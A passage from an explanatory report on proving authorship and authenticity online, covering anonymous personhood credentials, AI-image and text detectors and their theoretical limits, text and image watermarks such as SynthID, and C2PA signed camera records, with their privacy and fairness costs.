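2. Her phone creates a long secret number. The issuer signs it in a concealed form, without seeing the number, and records that Maria has received her credential.
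3. When Maria joins an online forum, her phone calculates a pseudonym from the secret number and the forum's name. The same secret and name always produce the same pseudonym, but nobody can work backwards from it to the secret.
4. The phone sends the forum the pseudonym and a zero-knowledge proof, which is a way of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The statement here is that the pseudonym comes from a secret that the issuer signed.
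5. The forum verifies the proof and checks whether the pseudonym already has an account. If it doesn't, Maria can open one.

If Maria also joins a dating site, her phone calculates a different pseudonym. The forum, the dating site and the issuer can't use the credential to link her accounts, even if they compare their records. If the forum bans her, she can't return under a new name, because her phone would produce the same pseudonym.

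One person can get many phone numbers, email addresses and device keys, so these don't limit how many accounts that person can open. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential, so that no single institution controls access. A forum that accepts three issuers would allow up to three accounts per person. Someone who wanted 9,000 fake accounts would need credentials from at least 3,000 people.

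The credential doesn't show who is typing. Maria could let a chatbot write all her posts, and her credential would still pass the forum's check. Adler and colleagues accept this because they aim to limit the scale of deception. A fraudster could still have an AI run one verified dating profile, but not thousands.

For the same reason, the credential wouldn't solve the problem with coursework. It also wouldn't have protected Arup, since the fraudsters were presumably people and could have had valid credentials. The employee needed to know whether the person on the screen was the finance chief, which an anonymous credential is designed not to reveal.

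### Resale, exclusion and privacy

People already solve CAPTCHAs on behalf of bots for a fraction of a cent each, and Adler and colleagues expect a similar trade in credentials if each one can open unlimited accounts. Limiting each person to one account per site discourages selling because the seller gives up their own account, though someone who never meant to use the site loses nothing by selling. Expiry dates and repeated identity checks can shorten how long a sold credential works, but they also inconvenience honest holders.

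Exclusion is harder to fix. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may find it especially difficult to get or keep a credential. Issuers could accept other evidence, and websites could require a credential only for extra features. But the more a site lets people do without a credential, the less protection it has against fake accounts.

The cryptography protects privacy only partly. Sites can still track people through their browsers, for example, and a dishonest site could trick users into uploading identity documents. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. Readers might also dismiss anyone without a credential as a bot, much as a defendant can dismiss a real video as a deepfake. Adler and colleagues argue that having no credentials may be worse, because websites overwhelmed by fake accounts might demand everyone's legal name.

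### Current deployments

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issues a credential called World ID. People get one by letting a device called the Orb photograph their face and irises. Adler and Hitzig both worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, but the paper doesn't endorse any particular system.

World made its check available to all of Zoom's business customers in October 2026, according to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026). Software compares the Orb's picture with a new selfie and with frames from the video call, and a badge appears beside the participant if all three match. Unlike an anonymous credential, the badge is tied to a particular face, so it is more relevant to a fraud like the one at Arup. But one check keeps the badge on a Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days. A week-old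 badge is weak evidence of who is asking for a payment today, so a company would still be wise to call back.

The first firms to try it include Bain Capital and VanEck Funds, but World has not named any bank as a customer. Torpey notes that Bain Capital's crypto arm and another early partner, Pantera Capital, have bought World's cryptocurrency, which makes their involvement weaker evidence of demand.

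*Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that, according to World's advocates, it encrypts identities so the company can't read them and keeps no central database of individuals. Regulators have objected to how World collects the data. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in 2024 because it gathered more data than it needed. In 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there, and the Philippine privacy regulator ordered it to stop its activities. Both found that offering people cryptocurrency had made their consent invalid.

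Personhood credentials don't have to use biometrics or pay people to enrol, so these orders are not objections to such credentials in general. Adler and colleagues point to British Columbia, Canada, which has developed its own Person credential. A government that already issues identity documents wouldn't need to scan anyone's irises, but people would have to trust it not to decide who may speak online.

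## Detectors, watermarks and signed records in place of human judgment

Software may be able to establish where a file came from even when people can't. A detector looks for traces that a generator leaves by accident. A watermark is a hidden signal that the generator's developer adds so that matching software can find it later. A signed record of origin is cryptographically protected data about which camera or program made a file and any edits made since.

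### Detectors on new generators and compressed images

Developers usually build a detector by training a neural network on images labelled as real or AI-made. The network learns patterns that separate the two groups, such as odd regularities among neighbouring pixels. If the patterns are specific to the generators in the training set, the detector may miss images from a new generator.

Some detectors do well on current generators. In *DailyBench* (2026), a detector called FPD was nearly perfect on images from OpenAI's GPT-Image 2, Google's Nano Banana 2 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image, even after heavy JPEG compression. It was less accurate on FLUX.2 (82%) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (74%).

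JPEG compression makes files smaller by discarding fine detail, which many detectors rely on. Websites routinely compress the pictures people upload, so a detector's score on untouched files can be misleading. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) measured the effect on 20 sets of images. The table shows the average of two figures, the share of AI images caught and the share of real images passed, so guessing would score 50%.

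| JPEG quality | UnivFD | DDA | GAPL | CuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.7% | 85.0% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| 70 | 73.2% | 77.2% | 85.8% | 92.7% |
| 50 | 70.6% | 74.2% | 81.9% | 91.7% |
| 30 | 64.8% | 70.5% | 74.7% | 90.4% |

GAPL's error rate nearly triples between the top and bottom rows, while CuRe, the researchers' own detector, loses only about two points. So a detector can withstand compression, but many don't. *RealHD* (2026) found that every model tested became less accurate as compression increased.

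*TextRich* (2026) found the same weakness in its best detector of text-heavy images, such as posters and screenshots, made by GPT-Image-2. All the generated images in its dataset were PNG files, while some of the real ones were JPEGs. The detector may therefore have relied partly on file format, which would not help it catch a fake saved as a JPEG.

Detectors' false alarm rates vary even more than their detection rates. *SSAFE* (2026) compared four sets of training images by testing the resulting detectors on recent photographs and on images from 28 generators. A detector trained on the OpenFake set caught every GPT-Image-1 picture but also flagged 70% of the real photographs. One trained on a smaller, curated set caught 94% of the GPT-Image-1 pictures and flagged under 2% of the photographs. OpenFake covered 35 generators and the curated set only eight, so adding more generators to the training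 data doesn't guarantee a better detector.

Some detectors need no training. One type runs a picture through the part of a generator that compresses and rebuilds images, then measures how much the picture changed. AI-made pictures tend to change less than photographs. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tested this on 800 real and 700 AI images, mostly from older generators. Replacing only the component that measures the change raised the share of real–AI pairs ranked correctly from 74% to 82.5%. Compressing the image files slightly improved one version and weakened the other. Anyone relying on such a detector in court would need error rates for that exact version, measured on files compressed the same way as the disputed one.

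Text detectors look for habits of phrasing or for words that are unusually easy for a language model to predict. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues showed in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that both kinds became less reliable after software had reworded the text. They also cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which found that detectors were biased against people writing in English as a second language. A university that used such a detector could investigate those students more often than others, even if they were no more likely to have broken the rules.

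### A ceiling on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any detector, including ones nobody has invented yet:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen human text. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots the detector's hit rate against its false alarm rate as its threshold changes.

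The total variation distance (TV) measures how different the AI and human sources of text are. For any set of possible texts, the probability that an AI text falls in it may differ from the probability that a human text does. TV is the largest such difference across all sets. It is 0 if both sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

The texts that a detector flags are one such set. An AI text falls in it with a probability equal to the hit rate, and a human text with a probability equal to the false alarm rate. The gap between the two rates can't exceed TV, and the hit rate can't exceed 100%, so:

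hit rate ≤ the smaller of (false alarm rate + TV) and 1

The bound is the area under this limit. If TV is 0, the limit is the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1, and the area below it is 1/2. A larger TV raises the line by TV, which adds a strip of area TV. The part of the strip above the top of the square must be subtracted, because the hit rate can't exceed 100%. This part is a triangle with two sides of length TV, so its area is TV²/2.

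With TV at 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so no detector could put the AI text first in more than 68% of pairs. The table also shows how many AI texts a detector could catch while keeping false alarms to 1%.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest hit rate with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Even a ceiling of 0.994 allows at most a 90% hit rate if only one honest student in a hundred may be flagged.

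The proof doesn't establish how large TV is for real text, and nobody can measure it directly because there are far too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models imitate human writing more closely, which makes TV smaller. They found this pattern in a small artificial language and in rough estimates for the GPT-2 models, where the larger models produced text closer to human writing.

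The assumption may not hold for later chatbots, because developers train them to write answers people like, which isn't the same as imitating human writers. TV is also at least as large as the gap between a detector's hit rate and its false alarm rate. If Zhao and colleagues tested equal numbers of human and GPT-5 answers, their simple statistical model's 92.5% accuracy implies a gap of 85 percentage points, so TV was probably about 0.85 or more for those answers. Someone could still train a model to copy a particular group's style, which would reduce TV for that kind of text.

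### How longer and repeated samples help

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply that the bound is too pessimistic when a detector has more than one text from the same source. Their example is a social media account that may be a bot. One post might reveal very little, but the account may have hundreds for the detector to examine.

Suppose a detector flags 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts, and labels an account a bot if it flags most of the account's posts. With one post per account, it catches 60% of bots and mislabels 40% of people. With 25 independent posts, the figures are about 85% and 15%, and with 101 posts they are about 98% and 2%.

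Chakraborty and colleagues replace TV with the distance between collections of n texts. This distance approaches 1 exponentially as n grows, unless the two sources are identical. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/TV². If a new model halves the TV between its writing and human writing, the detector needs about four times as many texts.

Longer texts help for a similar reason, since every sentence adds some evidence. But sentences in one essay share a topic and a style, so they add less than the same number of separate texts would.

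Both results are correct, but they apply to different situations. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, makes clear that the reply depends on collecting more or longer samples of text. A platform can do this by reading everything an account has posted, but a lecturer often has only one essay, and the student may have written half the paragraphs. Collecting the student's earlier work doesn't help if only this essay came from a chatbot.

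### How a text watermark works

A developer can avoid the problem by adding a watermark, which makes the model's output differ from human text in a way that readers don't notice. This deliberately increases the total variation distance (TV) in the bound.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a simple method. A language model writes one token at a time, which is a word or part of a word. For each token it first gives every entry in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The watermark works as follows:

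1. Software turns the previous token into a number and uses it to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The share on the green list is γ, for example half.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model chooses its next token using the adjusted scores.

A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If "big" and "large" were equally likely and only "large" is green, the model chooses "large" 88% of the time. But if the model gives "Obama" a 99.9% chance of following "Barack", it writes "Obama" over 99% of the time even if "Obama" is red. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices between words that would serve about equally well.

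To check a text, software recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the language model, only the rule for making the lists. A person who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far the actual count is above that:

z = (g − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens and g is the number of green ones. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the standard deviation expected by chance. If half the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 tokens has 130 green ones, the surplus is 30 and the standard deviation about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Human text would score that high by chance less than once in 50,000 times.

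Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text if z is above 4, which would wrongly flag about 30 of every million human texts. In their tests on 200-token passages, this threshold caught 98.4% of the watermarked ones. In the passages it missed, the model had usually had few real choices of token, typically because it was repeating a text it had memorised. Choices are also limited in computer code, since changing a token might break the program.

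A watermark is easier to detect in longer text. If 65% of the tokens are green, z is 2.1 for 50 tokens, 4.2 for 200 and 9.5 for 1,000. A short email may therefore escape detection even if a model wrote all of it.

The false alarm rate comes from the random lists, so it should be the same for a native speaker and a learner of English. Texts that repeat a phrase many times are an exception. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a biography could collect dozens of green tokens by accident. The software can avoid this by counting each pair of tokens only once.

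### SynthID and its use in 2026

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for text, images, video and audio. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the text version, because Claude uses a variant of it. Suppose the model could describe the weather as either "overcast" or "grey". A random number would normally settle the choice, but SynthID derives that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. Over many sentences the model still uses both words as often as before, rather than favouring a list of words, but someone with the key can check whether the choices match the key more often than chance would predict.

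SynthID marks images and video by making tiny changes to the pixels, and audio by changing the sound's frequencies. Because the mark is part of the content, it can survive a screenshot that loses any attached data. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) says DeepMind researchers reported in 2025 that one version of the image mark was still detectable in 99.72% of cases after the most damaging changes they tested, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. For the next best method they tested, the figure was 83.37%.

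With those rates, a positive result multiplies the odds that an image carries the mark by about 1,000. Even if only one image in 100 were marked, a flagged image would have a 91% chance of being marked.

Google had put SynthID watermarks on more than 10 billion items by May 2025 (Google, *SynthID Detector*). By October 2026 the total was over 180 billion (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). That month Google opened its checking website to everyone. The site covers media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and will "soon" cover Apple's (Simons, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, 2026). Google says people make a million checks a day across its services.

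A "not detected" result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Suppose half of the images a newspaper receives are AI-made and 40% of those carry a mark the website can read. That result would lower the chance that an image is AI-made only from 50% to 37.5%. The drop would be even smaller for an image from a forger, who has a reason to choose a generator that doesn't add the mark.

Several companies now also mark text to comply with the EU AI Act's marking rule. Anthropic marks text from its new models worldwide and is adding the mark to older ones. In October 2026, OpenAI started marking ChatGPT text in the EU with a system called textGrain, which customers who build on its models can opt into elsewhere (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology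 with "significant limitations".

### When a mark is weak, missing or misleading

Editing weakens a text watermark. If a student rewrites half of the 200-token passage in their own words, the expected number of green tokens falls from 130 to 115 and z falls to 2.1, which is too low to flag. In a 1,000-token essay with the same mixture, z would still be about 4.7. Jonas Geiping, who helped develop the green-list method, says that rewording can remove a watermark but that a light edit won't be enough for a long document, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI also found in its own tests that editing can weaken its watermark (Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*).

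Watermarks on images and audio are usually sturdier, but heavy changes can weaken them too. A more basic limit is that anyone can run an open model that adds no watermark. People who download a model control the software that chooses its words or pixels, so the developer can't force them to keep a watermark.

A correctly detected watermark can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Claude's translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. If a student writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, the translation would be flagged, although the ideas and structure are the student's own. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that proofreading can also trigger the watermark. Anthropic says light corrections may leave too few of Claude's words to detect, so the result depends on how much of the text Claude changed.

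Sadasivan and colleagues also showed that someone can make human writing appear to carry a watermark. The low false alarm rates above cover only accidental matches, so even a very high z-score shouldn't settle a misconduct case by itself.

Checking text is also less convenient than checking pictures. Each company has its own key, and Anthropic's can't show whether another company's model wrote a passage. A lecturer who suspected AI use would have to check with every company separately and would still miss text from models that don't watermark their output.

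### Following a signed photograph

Unlike detectors and watermarks, signed records can provide positive evidence that a photograph is genuine. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026) explains that the signed data can include the camera that took a picture, the software that edited it and any use of AI.

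Suppose a photographer named Ana takes a picture of a flooded street with a C2PA camera.

1. **Capture.** The camera saves the picture and creates a record with details such as the time and the camera model.
2. **Hashing.** The camera calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and puts it in the record. Changing a single pixel would produce a completely different hash.
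3. **Signing.** The camera signs the record with a secret key stored inside it, much as a device key or a personhood credential produces a signature. It attaches a certificate that links the matching public key to the manufacturer.
4. **Editing.** Ana crops the picture in C2PA software. The program creates a second record that lists the crop, includes a hash of the new version and refers back to the camera's record. It signs this with its own key.
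5. **Checking.** A newspaper's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It uses the public key to verify the signature and checks that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer. The editor can then read the history.

If someone alters the file afterwards without C2PA software, the hashes won't match and the check will fail. They also can't write a new record in the camera's name without its secret key.

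The newspaper's software can confirm that the editing program signed a record of a crop, but the editor can't see what Ana removed without her original picture, which the newspaper may not have.

AI companies sign their output in the same way. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, checking one of its images can return the company's name, the model and the time the image was made. A valid signature therefore doesn't mean a picture is a photograph. The reader has to look at who signed it and what the record contains.

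### What valid and missing signatures show

A valid signature shows that a particular key signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since. Whether the record is true depends on the device or program that holds the key. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, demonstrated that a compromised phone can validly sign an image its camera never took.

A secure camera can sign a misleading picture too. If Ana had paid people to pose as flood victims, the camera would still have correctly recorded people in a flooded street. A genuine photograph from last year can also carry a false caption, though a reliable date in the record would help expose the error.

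She could also display an AI-generated image of a flood on a large screen and photograph it. The signature would be valid, because the camera did take the picture. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to prevent this by checking whether the subject is three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen.

A missing signature shows very little about whether a file is genuine, because most existing photographs come from cameras that don't sign their files, and genuine files often lose their records. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, screenshots, resizing and changes of file format as possible causes of this loss. OpenAI's checking tool therefore draws no conclusion about an image's origin when it finds neither a record nor a watermark.

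OpenAI now adds both a signed C2PA record and a SynthID watermark to its images. The record contains more detail, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Using both helps people recognise OpenAI's images, but it can't restore the signed record of a real photograph that has lost it.

### Cameras, phones and platforms in 2026

Professional cameras were among the first devices to sign photographs, and phones are now starting to do so. Google's Pixel 10 was the first smartphone with C2PA built in, and Google has announced video support for the Pixel 8, 9 and 10, according to daily.dev, a news site for programmers.

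Apple has chosen its own system for signing photos. The iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026, has a mode called Reference Image that signs the data at the camera's sensor. Apple's servers then turn the data into a viewable picture and sign it (InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026)). Signing at the sensor leaves fewer opportunities to swap in a fake, but newsrooms will need tools that can read both Apple's format and C2PA.

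In December 2026, Sony opened its Camera Verify service to individual photographers. It covers still pictures but not video. Photographers can share a report with entries such as "Camera captured" and "No AI edit", as shown in GadgetBond's *Sony launches Camera Verify to prove photo authenticity* (2026).

OpenAI has attached C2PA records to generated images since 2024, and Anthropic attaches them to several types of file that Claude produces. Meta plans to label pictures that came from a camera, according to daily.dev. Such labels would matter more to most people than the records themselves, because few users will run a verification tool before sharing a picture. The labels require platforms to preserve, or at least read, the records in uploaded files.

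### How detectors, watermarks and signed records compare

| | Detector | Watermark | Signed record from a camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to cooperate | Nobody | The generator's developer | The camera maker, and the programs and websites that handle the file |
| Cost of a wrong positive result | An honest person faces an accusation, or a real picture is rejected | The same, for example after an AI translation | A fake gains strong evidence that it is real |
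| Cost of a missing result | A fake passes | A fake passes | A genuine picture has less support |
| Direct effect of better generators | Fewer traces to find | Little | None on the signature |

A detector is the only option when a forger has used an unmarked generator and no genuine version of the file is available. But its developers have to keep retraining it, and a disputed file may come from a generator whose output it wasn't trained on.

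A watermark's strength doesn't depend on how human the output seems, so better generators don't directly weaken it. They can weaken it indirectly, though. If an unmarked model that used to write clumsy essays now writes good ones, a student has less reason to use a marked one.

Image generators can't forge a camera's digital signature by producing more realistic pictures. But they make it easier to create a convincing fake, which someone can display on a screen and photograph with a camera that signs the result. Camera makers therefore have to protect the signing key and also guard against photographs of screens.

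Detectors and signed records harm different people when they fail. A photographer whose real picture of a flood is flagged by a detector has to prove that she took it. If a compromised phone signs a fake, the signature may deceive everyone who trusts it, and the person shown will find the picture harder to deny. When a signed picture is the only evidence against someone, a court should probably demand more evidence about the device.

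### Privacy, cost and people without signing devices

A record that proves where and when someone took a picture can put that person in danger. A protester who films police violence may want to prove that the video is real without revealing their name, location or phone. Human rights groups have worked on this problem for years. One of them, WITNESS, helps people use video to document abuses. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recounts how WITNESS and its partners built their own tools after people dismissed real footage from Syria as fake.

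Designers can reduce the danger by leaving out names and making location optional. Sony lets photographers choose how to share their capture and editing history. Apple's design is meant to keep the photographer anonymous, but critics quoted by InfoQ object that the anonymity depends on Apple's servers. The photographer then has to trust Apple instead of the people who receive the picture.

Checking a file can also reveal the file, and who is checking it, to an outside company. To use Google's website, people must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account and upload the file. Rijo reports that Google deletes the file after returning the result but keeps a digital fingerprint of it for 24 hours. A journalist with a leaked photograph may not want to share it this way. C2PA records avoid this problem when the journalist can check them on their own computer.

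Text watermarks raise a different privacy concern because they might reveal who used the chatbot. Anthropic says neither its mark nor its key contains information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. That protects a whistleblower who used Claude to polish a letter, but it also means the mark can't help trace a fraudster.

Cost limits who can sign photographs. Sony sells its service to photographers through paid licences and supports only certain cameras (Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*). A news agency can afford this more easily than a tenant who wants to photograph mould for a court case. Phones with built-in signing don't need a separate licence, but people still have to buy a recent model. Camera makers could add signing to cheaper phones, which would need secure storage for the signing keys.

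People without cameras that sign their photographs are worse off if others treat unsigned pictures as suspect. The usual reply, that a missing signature proves nothing and shouldn't be held against them, is reasonable today but becomes less accurate as more cameras sign. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs are fake, and that no fake has a valid camera signature. If 5% of the genuine photographs are signed, an unsigned one has about a 10.5% chance of being fake. If 90% are signed, the chance rises to about 53%, even though the number of fakes is the same.

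Doubting unsigned pictures because signing has become common can be very unfair to an individual. If someone photographs a flood with a ten-year-old phone that can't sign pictures, the missing signature doesn't suggest that the picture is fake. A court can ask what device the person used and whether it could have signed the file, and can look for other evidence, such as a neighbour's photograph of the same flood. People scrolling through a news feed can't ask those questions, so platforms that label camera pictures may lead them to doubt genuine ones from people with older phones.
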